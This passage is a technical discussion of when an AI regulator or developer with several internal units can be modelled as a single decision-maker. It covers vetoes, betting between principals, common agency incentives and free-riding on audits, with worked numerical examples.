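Suppose that half the time the agency has quick approval in force and someone proposes long testing, and the other half it has long testing in force and someone proposes quick approval with the database. With both vetoes in place, neither proposal passes, so the safety unit gets an average of 2 and the growth unit gets 1.5. Now suppose the growth unit promises not to block the move to long testing, and the safety unit promises not to block the move to quick approval with the database. The agency still has long testing half the time, but in the other half it has quick approval with the database instead of without it. The safety unit's average rises to 2.5 and the growth unit's to 2.

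The simple trade can fail if one opportunity comes up more often. If the proposal for quick approval with the database accounts for three quarters of cases, the safety unit gives up long testing too often, and its average falls from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing the contract. If a one-time draw has a one-third chance of committing the safety unit to waive its veto, long testing remains in force three quarters of the time overall. The safety unit's average then rises to 2.75, and the growth unit's rises from 1.25 to 1.5.

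The general proof covers three options where the group prefers the first to the second but will not switch between either of them and the third. A suitable contract can always shift some probability from the second option to the first. Preferences without such a trio already fit a utility function, so a group that keeps making these contracts should end up acting as one decision-maker.

Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive argument and list its weak points. If the members disagree about which proposals are likely to come up, no contract may look good to both. They may also fail to agree on how to split the gains. Wentworth and Lorell also assume that the members look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they later vote, which is odd unless someone else designs the arrangement for them.

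Other theorists accept that a group may leave some options unranked. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) starts from the condition that a group should rank one option at least as high as another only if some member does. This implies that the group must be more indecisive than any member whose utility carries weight, at least in a setting where members may be unsure which probabilities to use. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) considers members who themselves leave some risky options unranked, a problem Danan, Gajdos and Tallon studied in 2013. On this view, a modeller who assigns the agency a complete ranking attributes opinions to it that nobody in it holds.

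Whether a real overseer's decisions can be described by one goal depends largely on whether its units can make lasting promises. A company's chief executive can arrange a trade between the product team and the safety team, remember who gave up what, and enforce the trade at the next launch. Two units of a government agency may have no legal power to waive a veto that a statute gives them, and their leaders may change before a promised concession is due. Wentworth and Lorell's argument therefore supports modeling a developer with a strong chief executive as one decision-maker more strongly than it supports modeling an agency with two statutory vetoes that way.

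## Units that disagree about the facts

Units in an agency or company can have different beliefs as well as different goals. A developer's safety unit may expect a new model to fail dangerously in testing while its product unit expects a clean result. Harsanyi's theorem, which represents the group's goal as a fixed weighted sum of the units' utilities, assumes that all the units use the same probabilities. When they don't, each unit may want to trade influence in circumstances it thinks unlikely for more influence in circumstances it thinks likely, but fixed weights rule out that trade.

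*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) works out what form the exchange must take. In its model, two principals are about to build or hire one agent, which could be a robot, a company or an AI system. Before the agent starts work, they choose its policy, a rule that fixes what it will do after every possible series of observations. Each principal has its own utility function and its own probabilities for how the world works and what the agent will observe, and uses these to calculate expected utility. They want a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would give one of them more expected utility without giving the other less.

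### The cake example

Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it instead gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, Alice, who thinks red is 90% likely, expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27. Bob, who thinks green is 90% likely, also expects 27. Both therefore prefer this policy, although they cannot both be right about the odds.

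A robot with fixed weights cannot follow it. Suppose the robot sees the cake and then maximizes r times Alice's utility plus 1 − r times Bob's. Whatever the colour, giving Alice everything scores 30r, giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − r) and cutting the cake in half scores 20. If r is between ⅓ and ⅔, the robot always cuts the cake in half. Below ⅓ Bob always gets all of it, and above ⅔ Alice does. When r is exactly ⅓, cutting the cake ties with giving it all to Bob, so the robot could use the colour to break the tie, but Alice would still never get more than half. Likewise, Bob would never get more than half when r is exactly ⅔. Every fixed weighting therefore leaves at least one of them with less than 27.

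### How the weights move

Critch and Russell's main theorem describes every Pareto-optimal policy. At each step, the agent maximizes a weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, each calculated from that principal's own beliefs. The weights start at agreed values, and each then changes in proportion to how well that principal's beliefs predicted what the agent has observed.

For a safety unit S and a product unit P whose weights add up to 1, an observation o changes the safety unit's weight from w_S to

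w_S′ = w_S × p_S(o) / (w_S × p_S(o) + w_P × p_P(o))

Here p_S(o) and p_P(o) are the probabilities that the two units gave to o, given the agent's earlier observations and its actions.

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, because the units' weights can be read as probabilities. The proof relies on the agent being able to pick between policies at random at the start, which means that every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a fixed weighted sum of the expected utilities that the two units calculate in advance. That sum is also the expected utility of one imaginary decision-maker who is unsure which of two worlds is real. In one, the safety unit is right about the facts and its utility function is the one to pursue, and in the other, the same is true of the product unit. The units' weights are the probabilities this decision-maker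 gives to the two worlds, revised as evidence arrives. If the units always make the same predictions, the weights stay constant and Harsanyi's result holds.

Suppose an outside laboratory tests the developer's model every month, whatever the developer decides about release. The safety unit is certain that each test has a 40% chance of finding a dangerous failure, and the product unit is certain that the chance is 10%. They start with equal weights, and each month's release decision affects only that month. They value full release, restricted release and delay as the licensing agency's safety and growth units did in the previous section. The company therefore delays when the safety unit's weight is above about 0.67, restricts the release when it is between about 0.44 and 0.67, and releases fully when it is below about 0.44.

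| Month | Test result | Safety unit's probability | Product unit's probability | Safety unit's weight | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None yet | – | – | 0.50 | Restricted release |
| 1 | Dangerous failure | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.80 | Delay |
| 2 | No failure | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.73 | Delay |

In the first month, the calculation gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for the safety unit and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for the product unit, so the safety unit's weight becomes 0.20/0.25 = 0.80. In the second month, the results are 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so its weight falls to 0.48/0.66 = 0.73. One more month without a failure would lower the weight to 0.64, and the company would go back to a restricted release.

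Neither unit has changed what it wants or, because each is certain of its own figure, its view of what each option is worth. Units that were less certain would learn from the tests. As their predictions became more alike, the weights would move less, but the weights would not necessarily return to 0.50.

### Apparent changes of goal

This company's caution after a failed test would not look odd to someone who modelled it as one decision-maker, because a single principal who was unsure of the failure rate might also delay. But the evidence would affect only the principal's decisions that depend on the failure rate. In Critch and Russell's model, the failed test gives the safety unit more say over everything the policy covers, which might include how to divide next year's computing time. They compare this to a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The answer doesn't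 affect anything else the bettors do, but whoever is holding the money needs it to settle the bet.

A utility function fitted to the company's earlier decisions would therefore give wrong predictions after the test, even if the modeller updated the company's beliefs correctly. The imaginary decision-maker with the hidden coin fits the company's behaviour, but it treats facts about the world as evidence about what is worth wanting. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, acknowledges that philosophers often regard this as a mistake. He adds that a person who acted roughly this way might experience the change of weights as finding the answer to a moral question. Officials in such an agency might likewise say, sincerely, that it had learned to care more about safety.

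An AI system built to serve two units could show the same pattern. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent that moves around a grid on behalf of two principals. Principal 1 wants it to reach goal 1 and believes every move works as intended. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes each move has a 20% chance of sending it to the wrong square.

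When every move worked, the agent set off towards goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. Under Principal 2's beliefs, those eight successes had a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so the odds in Principal 1's favour had risen about sixfold. When moves could fail, the first one did, and Principal 1's weight dropped to zero because Principal 1 had ruled out failure. An overseer who saw only the turn towards goal 1 might report that the agent's goals had drifted, although it was still following its original policy.

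### Commitment and common knowledge

The theorem assumes that the principals keep to the policy they chose. Critch and Russell suggest that contracts which openly settle bets could make negotiations more successful, but only if the principals still honour the contracts after the bets are settled. They also note that principals usually remain present after the agent starts work, and that the model does not cover any control the principals continue to exercise.

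The units' initial beliefs must also be common knowledge. Each unit knows what the other believes, knows that the other knows this, and so on, and still sees no reason to change its own mind. This condition is hard to meet inside a developer. If the safety unit expects failures because it has run tests that the product unit has not seen, the product unit should treat the forecast as information, not bet against it. Critch suggests that a principal might give up some weight in exchange for what the other knows. He also warns that principals may have reasons to misreport their beliefs or exaggerate how well they could do without an agreement.

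Critch and Russell argue mathematically and give no evidence about real organisations. Government agencies are probably far from meeting their premises. As with trades of vetoes, an agency's units may be unable to make lasting promises, and statutes typically give each office its powers regardless of how accurate its forecasts are. A developer has more freedom, and its launch plan could give the safety unit the release decision if a test finds a certain kind of failure. For this to work as a bet, the safety unit would have to give something up if the test finds no such failure, such as its right to ask for more delay.

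A unit whose warnings come true may gain influence even if nobody planned for it to. But this may be only because its colleagues have started to trust its forecasts, which changes the group's beliefs but not its goal. Critch and Russell's theorem predicts that the unit will also gain influence over questions of value.

### When the losing unit can renegotiate

After the failed test in the example, the product unit's weight is only 0.2, so it has good reason to reopen the agreement. Desai and colleagues ran 100 simulations from each position their agent reached to estimate the reward the losing principal would expect from then on. Principal 2 still expected to do well until the agent turned towards goal 1, at which point the principal's expected reward fell sharply. They note that a party in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation.

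If renegotiation always restores the original shares, the bet is worthless. Suppose Bob can insist on half the cake after seeing that it is red, and Alice can do the same if it is green. Each then gets 20, the same as under the fixed weights.

Beker and Espino (2015), in *Short-Term Momentum and Long-Term Reversal of Returns under Limited Enforceability*, studied a case between full commitment and none. The paper is about stock prices, but the mathematics is closely related. People with different beliefs share the risks to their incomes, and anyone can leave at any time and live on their own income from then on. In the best arrangements that nobody would choose to leave, the weights follow the rule in Critch and Russell's theorem until one person's weight would fall below the minimum needed to keep that person in. That weight then stays at the minimum until the evidence starts to favor that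 person's beliefs.

This option to leave keeps everyone's consumption above some positive level, however wrong their beliefs, whereas without it people with correct beliefs eventually hold all the wealth. In Beker and Espino's case of two people who never revise their different beliefs, the weights also never settle.

In the monthly testing example, suppose the product unit would take its case to the chief executive if its weight fell below 0.3. The failed test then raises the safety unit's weight to 0.70 instead of 0.80. After one month without a failure, that weight falls to 0.61, and the company returns to a restricted release a month earlier than it would under a binding agreement. A real minimum weight would vary with what the unit could get by leaving. A unit with a statutory veto or allies in the legislature would probably have a high minimum. If the two units' minimums came close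 to adding up to 1, the weights could hardly move, and a model with fixed weights would be nearly right.

### Objections to betting between units

The policy in the cake example is efficient only when judged by what Alice and Bob believed in advance. Whatever the colour, it produces a total utility of 30, while cutting the cake in half would have produced 40.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler argue in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2001) that a group need not respect a unanimous preference when its members want different results and agree only because their beliefs also conflict. In their example, two men who want opposite results both want to fight a duel because each is at least 85% sure that he will win. Mongin discussed such cases as "spurious unanimity" in a paper he wrote in 1997 and published in 2016.

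*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) later proposed accepting a unanimous preference only if some shared belief could justify it for everyone. The cake bet fails this test because Alice would want it only if the chance of a red cake were at least ⅔, and Bob only if it were at most ⅓.

The objection is strong for a public agency, whose units would be betting with other people's safety, and weaker for a company whose units share a software assistant. In both cases it concerns what overseers ought to do, but units bargaining for their own ends may still make such bets.

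### Combining beliefs as well as goals

A group can avoid internal bets by agreeing on one forecast before it decides anything. Gilboa and colleagues require the group to respect unanimous choices only when they rest on identical beliefs. Under this requirement, the group's utility function and probabilities must both be weighted averages of its members'. If two units put the chance of a failed test at 40% and 10%, equal weights give a group forecast of 25%.

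Dietrich (2021) shows in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that averaging beliefs in this way leads to inconsistent plans. He uses a version of the duel in which the second man may have a better weapon. The averaged probabilities are 0.5 that the first man is stronger, 0.1 that the second is stronger and 0.4 that the second has the better weapon. The group values a win for the first man at 0.5, a win for the second at −2 and no duel at 0.

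Both men then learn that there is no better weapon. If the group applies Bayes' rule to its averages, the chance that the first man is stronger rises to 0.83, and the duel is worth about 0.08. If each man updates separately and the group averages their new beliefs, the chance is 0.72, and the duel is worth −0.19. So a group that had planned to allow the duel if it heard this news would forbid it when the news came.

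Dietrich proves that only one family of rules avoids the problem, given at least three possible states of the world, group preferences that change smoothly with the members', and respect for unanimity whenever the members share all their beliefs. The group still averages utilities, but it combines probabilities geometrically. For two units, its probability for a state s is proportional to

p_S(s)^a × p_P(s)^(1−a)

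where a is the weight on the safety unit's beliefs. In the duel, both orders of calculation then give a chance of 0.80 and a value of about 0.01. For the two units' forecasts of a failed test, equal weights give about 21%.

A group that follows such a rule fits the unitary model exactly. The weights on its members' values do not depend on their beliefs, so evidence changes the group's forecasts but not its goal. But the group must sometimes overrule all its members. Before the news about the weapon, both men want the duel, but the group values it at −0.74. A unit can also distort the joint forecast by being too certain. If its beliefs carry any weight, the group must give zero probability to every state to which the unit gives zero probability.

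*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* contains a related impossibility result. Under its two conditions for respecting unanimous preferences, a group can take every member's preferences into account only if they all share a single set of probabilities.

Even agreement about probabilities can be misleading. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses members who agree only because each has different private information. For example, the safety unit might put the chance of a serious incident at 20% because it has seen a bad test result, while the product unit arrives at 20% because it knows of a weakness in the access controls. Averaging their forecasts gives 20%, although the two findings together would probably justify a higher figure.

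How units reach decisions can therefore matter as much as how far apart their goals are. The unitary model fits an agency better when every unit must use the forecasts of a single office than when each unit brings its own forecasts to the negotiation.

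## Overseers that reward and punish separately

In the models discussed so far, an agency's units agree on one policy, by vote, formula or contract, before applying it to the developer. Under common agency, each unit sets its own rewards and penalties, and the developer responds to their sum. For example, the safety unit may impose suspensions while the growth unit grants computing time. In the standard model, separate overseers give the developer weaker incentives than a single overseer would, even when they want the same things from it.

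### Common agency

Bernheim and Whinston's *Common Agency* (1986) distinguishes delegated from intrinsic common agency. In delegated common agency, several parties voluntarily give the same agent the right to make decisions for them. The paper's main example is wholesale trade, where one broker may sell for several manufacturers. In intrinsic common agency, the decisions are the agent's own, but they affect several parties who each try to influence the agent. Examples are a firm that pays both state and federal taxes and a brand manager who answers to both a marketing and a financial vice-president.

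A broker can turn a manufacturer away. A developer cannot turn a regulator away without leaving the market, so its relationship with the agency's units is intrinsic. It accepts both units' terms or neither, which means that a generous grant from one unit can keep it in business under harsh fines from the other. (An AI system that takes instructions from two teams is also a common agent, though it may not respond to payments.)

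Bernheim and Whinston's model of common agency applies when each principal sets its terms independently. They are willing to treat a company's shareholders as a single principal, even when the shareholders disagree about the company's aims, because formal procedures let shareholders make one collective decision on managers' pay.

In that model, each principal announces payments that depend on results, and the agent adds them up and chooses an action that the principals cannot see. Any principal can undo what the others have offered. If the safety unit pays $2 million for a clean test, the growth unit can cancel that payment by cutting its own grant by $2 million whenever a test is clean, and then add whatever terms it likes. The arrangement is stable only when no principal wants to change the total payments.

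The units never overpay for the action they get, because if a cheaper set of payments would produce the same action, any one unit could switch to it and keep the saving. But they often get the wrong action. For a special case in which the hidden action is effort, Bernheim and Whinston give conditions under which the agent works less than the principals would want if they cooperated. These include that the agent dislikes risk and that the cheapest way to induce more effort adds most to the payments that are already high. With J principals, each weighs only 1/J of the gain from extra effort against the full cost of inducing it.

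### A model with noisy test scores

The economist Avinash Dixit published a version of this argument with linear rewards in 1996. *Incentives for Effort* (2009), a set of lecture notes on the economics of uncertainty, works through the case of two principals. The setup is the same as in the earlier testing example, except that testing effort e now costs the developer ke²/2, so testing is more expensive when k is higher. The test score is effort plus noise with variance σ², and r measures the developer's dislike of risk.

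Two units, i and j, each reward the score, with incentive strengths b_i and b_j. The developer responds only to the total, b = b_i + b_j, and chooses e = b/k. The noise in its income is as bad for it as losing rσ²b²/2 for sure. Each unit also sets a fixed payment, which can be negative, and the two payments together must be high enough to keep the developer willing to stay in the market.

Suppose unit i values each unit of testing at B_i. If its terms make the developer better off, it can take the gain back by lowering the fixed payment. It therefore chooses b_i to maximise the combined gain of itself and the developer, treating b_j as given:

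(B_i + b_j) × b/k − b²/(2k) − rσ²b²/2

The amount of testing is b/k. Each unit of it is worth B_i to unit i and earns the developer b_j from the other unit. The second term is the cost of effort and the third is the cost of risk. At the best choice, a small change in b makes no difference to the sum. Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying by k gives

B_i + b_j − b − rkσ²b = 0

Since b − b_j is b_i, this becomes

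b_i = B_i − rkσ²b

For a single principal, b_i is the whole of b and B_i is the total value B, so b = B/(1 + rkσ²). This is the earlier formula with the cost of effort included. With n units whose values add up to B, there are n equations like the one above. Adding them up gives b = B − n·rkσ²b, and therefore

b = B/(1 + n·rkσ²)

*Incentives for Effort* solves the two-principal case in full, with the same result, and states the formula for n principals without deriving it.

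Suppose B = 1, rkσ² = 1, and only the safety unit values testing. The last column of the table shows the value of the testing minus the costs of effort and risk, with k = 1.

| Units able to reward or penalise the score | Safety unit's incentive | Each other unit's incentive | Total incentive | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | – | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

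With two units, the growth unit penalises good test scores. *Incentives for Effort* explains this penalty as a relatively cheap way to reduce the agent's effort, which lowers the fixed payment that the agent needs. Risk is also essential, because the penalty disappears from the formula when r or σ² is zero. The safety unit's reward makes the developer's income depend on luck, and the growth unit in effect sells insurance against this by offering a grant that rises when the score is low. In return, the developer accepts a lower fixed payment. The safety unit responds by raising its own reward from 0.50 to 0.67, but the total still falls.

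An agency might well set up a relief fund for developers that lose money after a bad test result. This would have the same effect on testing as a penalty for good safety scores, which an agency is unlikely to announce.

The total reward can fall even when the two units agree. If each values testing at ½, each offers a reward of 1/6, and the total is again 1/3. Unit i's calculation includes b_j, the reward the other unit offers for testing, whereas a joint calculation would include B_j, the value of testing to that other unit. Because of the noise, every unit offers less for testing than it thinks testing is worth, so each one undercounts the benefit to the others.

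Going from one unit to two cuts testing by a third but net value by only about 11%, because the developer saves effort and bears less risk. This calculation leaves out harm to anyone whose interests neither unit represents.

### Predicting the developer's response

A modeller who knew all these numbers but treated the two units as one would predict an incentive strength of 0.50, when the true figure is 0.33. Predictions about changes would be wrong in the same proportion. If an incident raised the value of testing from 1 to 2, the unitary model would predict that testing would rise by 0.50, but it would actually rise by 0.33 with two units and 0.20 with four.

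Reading only the safety unit's rules would be even more misleading. As the number of units increases from one to four, the safety unit's reward for a good score rises from 0.50 to 0.80, while testing falls from 0.50 to 0.20.

Fitting the unitary model to past behaviour could hide the error. The total incentive depends on the number of units only through the product n·rkσ², so two units facing a developer with risk aversion r produce the same total as one unit facing a developer with risk aversion 2r. The fitted model would overestimate the developer's risk aversion but correctly predict the effect of a new value of testing or a less noisy score. If the agency merged its two units, however, testing would rise by half, and the fitted model could not explain the increase. The inflated estimate of r would also give wrong answers if used for another purpose, such as predicting how much insurance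 the developer would buy.

Reducing measurement noise, perhaps through better audits, increases testing by a larger proportion when there are more units. Lowering rkσ² from 1 to 0.5 raises testing by a third with one unit, by half with two and by two thirds with four.

The number of units matters little when rkσ² is small. At 0.1, the total incentive is 0.91 with one unit, 0.83 with two and 0.71 with four. At zero, the number of units makes no difference. Bernheim and Whinston prove a more general version of this. In the standard model, separate principals can achieve what they would achieve together if the agent is indifferent to risk, if it does not care which action it takes, or if its favourite action is also the one the principals jointly prefer. In exactly these cases, a single principal would lose nothing by being unable to observe the agent's action. In other cases, separate principals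 achieve less than they would together if the agent adjusts its behaviour smoothly as incentives change, but they may still do as well if the agent has only a few options and one is far better for them than the rest.

The more a developer minds noise in its test scores, therefore, the more the unitary model overstates its response. A start-up whose only product is awaiting a licence might mind a great deal. A large company that sells many products could probably absorb one unlucky result, so a unitary model of its overseer would be more accurate. Bernheim and Whinston's argument and the one in the lecture notes are both mathematical, and neither includes measurements from real agencies.

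### Limiting what each unit can reward

Suppose the law forbids the growth unit to base its grants on test scores. Its incentive on testing is then zero, and the safety unit's equation becomes b_S = B − rkσ²b_S. The solution is b_S = 0.50, the same as for a single principal. A similar rule for release speed would restore the growth unit's incentive on its own task. *Incentives for Effort* cautions that keeping information in separate compartments or restricting the rewards principals can offer is difficult in practice, especially in politics.

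A simple ban on penalising good scores would work equally well in this example, because the growth unit would choose zero if it could not go lower. The ban would have no effect when both units value testing at ½, since neither would impose a penalty.

Confining each unit to its own task restores the joint result only if the costs of the two tasks are separable, meaning that work on one does not raise the marginal cost of the other. But testing and release speed often compete for the same engineers. Suppose each unit of work on one task raises the marginal cost of the other by half a unit, both tasks are worth 1, and k and rσ² are also 1. *Incentives for Effort* gives the joint solution for such tasks, and the method used above gives the other two rows.

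| Arrangement | Incentive on each task | Net value of both tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Units decide jointly | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Each unit rewards only its own task | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| Each unit can reward or penalise both tasks | 0.25 | 0.23 |

When the units decide jointly, they keep rewards moderate because a stronger reward for testing draws engineers away from release work. A unit restricted to its own task has less reason to hold back, so the two compete for the developer's staff by raising rewards. The restriction makes incentives too strong, and in this example the result is slightly worse than with no restriction.

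Bernheim and Whinston suggest two other remedies. One is a "principals' principal", a body that is indifferent to risk and rewards the units according to results but cannot deal with the agent. A legislature that tied the units' budgets to test results might approximate this. The other is an intermediary that is also indifferent to risk. The units would reward the intermediary, and it alone would set the agent's terms. In an AI agency, the intermediary could be a single licensing desk.

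Both remedies can produce the result that the principals would reach by cooperating. The first does so only if the higher body cannot deal with the developer, and the second only if the units can no longer deal with it directly. Payments between units that can both still deal with the developer do not change the outcome, because each unit can undo them through the terms it sets for the developer. Putting one unit in charge of paying the others therefore will not make the unitary model accurate while all of them can still reward or penalise the developer.

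*Incentives in Common Agency* proposes a different solution based on contingent monitoring. Under this scheme, principals with conflicting views would coordinate their rewards so that the agent saw its tasks as complementary, provided its risk aversion fell fast enough as it grew richer.

### Actions that the overseers can see

Overseers can see when a developer releases a model and who gets access, but they cannot easily see how carefully it tests. Separate overseers may do much better with the actions they can see. Dixit, Grossman and Helpman (1997), in *Common Agency and Coordination*, study principals who know everything relevant and offer the agent a non-negative payment for each action it might take.

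Dixit and colleagues show that such a game has an equilibrium in which the agent's action is Pareto-optimal for the principals and the agent together. In this equilibrium, every principal's offers are "truthful". If a principal values one action $3 million more than another, it offers $3 million more for it, as long as both payments are positive. Another 1986 paper by Bernheim and Whinston had proved a similar result for cases where money is worth the same to everyone at every level of income. Dixit and colleagues extend it to more general preferences.

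In this hypothetical release decision, the developer itself is indifferent between the three options. Values and offers are in millions of dollars.

| Option | Value to safety unit | Value to growth unit | Total value | Safety unit's offer | Growth unit's offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Restricted release | 5 | 7 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Delay | 8 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 |

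The developer can earn 6 from any of the three options, so it is willing to choose the restricted release, which has the highest total value. The safety unit is left with 5 − 3 = 2 and the growth unit with 7 − 3 = 4. Neither unit can do better by changing only its own offers. For example, the safety unit would have to pay at least 6 to get a delay, which would leave it with at most 2.

A single overseer with the same total values would also choose the restricted release, but would have to pay the developer almost nothing, because the developer has no preference of its own. The unitary model predicts the right action here but underestimates the developer's earnings by about 6.

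Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that their model can have other equilibria, some of them inefficient. In the example, suppose the safety unit offers 8 only for a delay, and the growth unit offers 8 only for a full release. The developer can then choose the full release, which has a total value of only 10. To get the restricted release instead, either unit would have to pay 8 on its own. Neither will offer that much, because the restricted release is worth less than 8 to each of them.

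Dixit and colleagues give two reasons to expect the efficient outcome. Each principal always has a truthful schedule among its best responses, whatever the other principals do, so it loses essentially nothing by being truthful. Principals may also settle on truthful offers as the obvious choice because those offers lead to an efficient result. This is plausible for units that negotiate with the same developers every month, but less convincing for two offices that rarely speak to each other and might never think to make an offer for the compromise.

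Even an efficient outcome can be bad for the principals. Dixit and colleagues apply their theory to interest groups (the principals) that lobby a government (the agent) for taxes, subsidies and direct transfers. The groups seek only direct transfers, which are the least wasteful instrument, but they compete so hard that under mild additional assumptions the government captures all the gains. They would be better off if they could all commit in advance not to lobby for transfers, even though this could lead to more wasteful measures such as production subsidies.

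### Biased overseers

Separate overseers can also compensate for each other's faults. Costa, Ferreira and Moreira (2005), in *Biased managers, organizational design, and incentive provision*, compare a hierarchy with a matrix organisation, in which an employee answers to more than one manager. In their model, choosing between the two means trading off the strength of incentives against their balance across tasks. The better choice shifts from a hierarchy to a matrix as managers' biases go from small to large.

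The linear model can illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers. Suppose the public values testing and quick release at 1 each, the costs of the two tasks are separable, and k and rσ² are both 1. An agency head who favours safety values testing at 1.6 and quick release at 0.4. She sets incentives of 0.8 for testing and 0.2 for quick release, and the net value to the public is 0.32.

Suppose two units with opposite biases replace her. One values testing at 0.8 and quick release at 0.2, and the other does the reverse. Each task has a combined value of 1, so the total incentive on each is 0.33, and the net value to the public is 0.44. These incentives are weaker than they should be, but they are balanced.

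| Overseer | Incentive on testing | Incentive on quick release | Net value to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased head | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mildly biased head (values of 1.2 and 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Two units with opposite biases | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Strongly biased head (values of 1.6 and 0.4) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

In this example, two units do better than one head when her values are further apart than about 1.33 and 0.67. A unitary model with balanced goals would correctly predict that the two units reward both tasks equally, but it would overstate how strongly they reward them. The advantage also depends on the units having opposite biases. If both favoured quick release, splitting the agency would weaken the incentives without balancing them.

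### Two regulators with separate projects

Two regulators can produce stronger incentives than one even when neither is biased. *Common Agency, Organizational Design and the Hold-Up Problem* (Carrasco, 2010) models a firm that carries out two public projects and alone knows how efficient it is. A regulator that insisted on the lowest possible costs would have to leave an efficient firm a large profit, because that firm could otherwise pretend to be less efficient. A single regulator therefore tolerates higher costs to limit the profit.

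If each project has its own regulator, tolerating higher costs does less to reduce the firm's profit. The more effort the firm puts into one project, the harder effort on the other becomes. When one regulator tolerates higher costs, the firm shifts effort to the other project, so its profit falls by less than it would if the other project's cost stayed fixed. Both regulators therefore demand lower costs than a single regulator would, except from the most efficient type of firm, for which the demands are the same.

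The firm also keeps more profit, which gives it a stronger reason to invest in its own abilities beforehand. No contract can specify this investment, and a single regulator would take more of the gains once the firm had invested. An AI developer might face the same problem when deciding whether to build better testing tools, if it expects its regulator to keep raising its demands until little of the benefit remains. With two regulators, it might build more of these tools than a unitary model would predict.

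Carrasco contrasts his result with that of Laffont and Tirole, who argued in 1993 that managers of private firms face weak incentives because they answer to both shareholders and regulators. His result also differs from Dixit's because his model assumes that the firm is indifferent to risk and that each regulator can base rewards only on the costs of its own project. The regulators' rivalry resembles the bidding for shared engineers in the testing model, where it made incentives too strong. In Carrasco's model, it improves efficiency because the incentives a single regulator would offer are too weak.

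An AI agency could fit either model. If one office oversees cybersecurity and another oversees biological risks, and each can act only on its own tests, Carrasco's model may fit better, especially when the developer knows far more than the agency about what compliance costs. If every office sees the same noisy safety score and can separately reward or penalize the developer based on it, Dixit's model fits better.

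## Monitoring by several units

An overseer can reward a good test score only if somebody runs the test and reports the result honestly. In a unitary model, the overseer pays for an audit whenever the findings are worth more than the audit costs, and it then knows whatever its auditors found. In a real agency, each unit may leave an expensive audit to the others, which economists call free-riding, or an inspector may hide a bad result in return for a favour from the developer.

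### Leaving the audit to others

An invented example, simpler than the published models, shows how free-riding works. A thorough audit of the developer's newest model costs 6. The findings are worth 12 to each unit of the agency, whether or not that unit paid for the audit, because the units share them. A single overseer would always audit, for a net gain of 6.

Suppose two units decide at the same time whether to audit, without consulting each other. A unit that audits gets 12 − 6 = 6 for certain. A unit that doesn't audit gets 12 if the other does and nothing otherwise. The two choices are equally good when the other unit audits half the time. If both units behave alike, each audits half the time, and the chance that neither audits is ½ × ½ = 25%.

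If n units each audit with the same probability p, each unit must face a 50% chance that at least one of the others audits, so (1 − p)^(n−1) = ½.

| Units | Chance that each unit audits | Chance that nobody audits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 21% | 40% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% |

As the number of units goes from one to four, the total value of the audit rises from 12 to 48, but the audit becomes less likely to happen.

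An arrangement in which one unit always audits and the others never do is also stable. If a statute or long habit determines who audits, the unitary model correctly predicts that the audit will take place. Free-riding is therefore a greater danger when several units have recently acquired overlapping duties. Habit is not enough if the audit costs 15, because no unit would pay for it alone, even though it is worth 24 to two units together. Somebody would then have to order or fund it.

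### Better audits with worse results

In *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, Gailmard (2009) analyses a richer version of this problem, in which two congressional committees want a government bureau to carry out a project cheaply. The committees can see the project's cost, but only the bureau knows how much of it was avoidable. Before setting rewards, each committee can pay C for an audit that reveals this with probability π. Both committees learn the result, whoever paid for it. The committees agree on what the bureau should do, so any loss of control comes from there being two of them.

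A successful audit has an unusually large benefit when several committees oversee a bureau. Without one, the committees' separate rewards give the bureau weaker incentives than a single overseer would. If the audit reveals the truth, the committees can get as much effort from the bureau as a single, fully informed overseer could.

Let G be each committee's gain from knowing the truth. The first audit is worth πG to each committee. A second audit helps only if the first fails, so it is worth π(1 − π)G. Each committee compares the cost with its own gain, although the other committee gains just as much. When π is above ½, the committees therefore do too little auditing if C is between πG and 2πG, or between π(1 − π)G and 2π(1 − π)G. (This leaves out private benefits, such as publicity for the committee that exposes waste, which Gailmard includes.)

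More reliable audits widen the range of costs at which this happens. They can even lower the committees' joint value (what both gain from the information, minus the cost of the audits), as in this example with G = 10 and C = 2.

| Chance that an audit succeeds | Audits by two committees | Joint value | Audits by a single overseer | Value to a single overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2 | 14.2 | 2 | 14.2 |
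| 0.75 | 1 | 13.0 | 2 | 14.75 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 16.0 | 1 | 16.0 |

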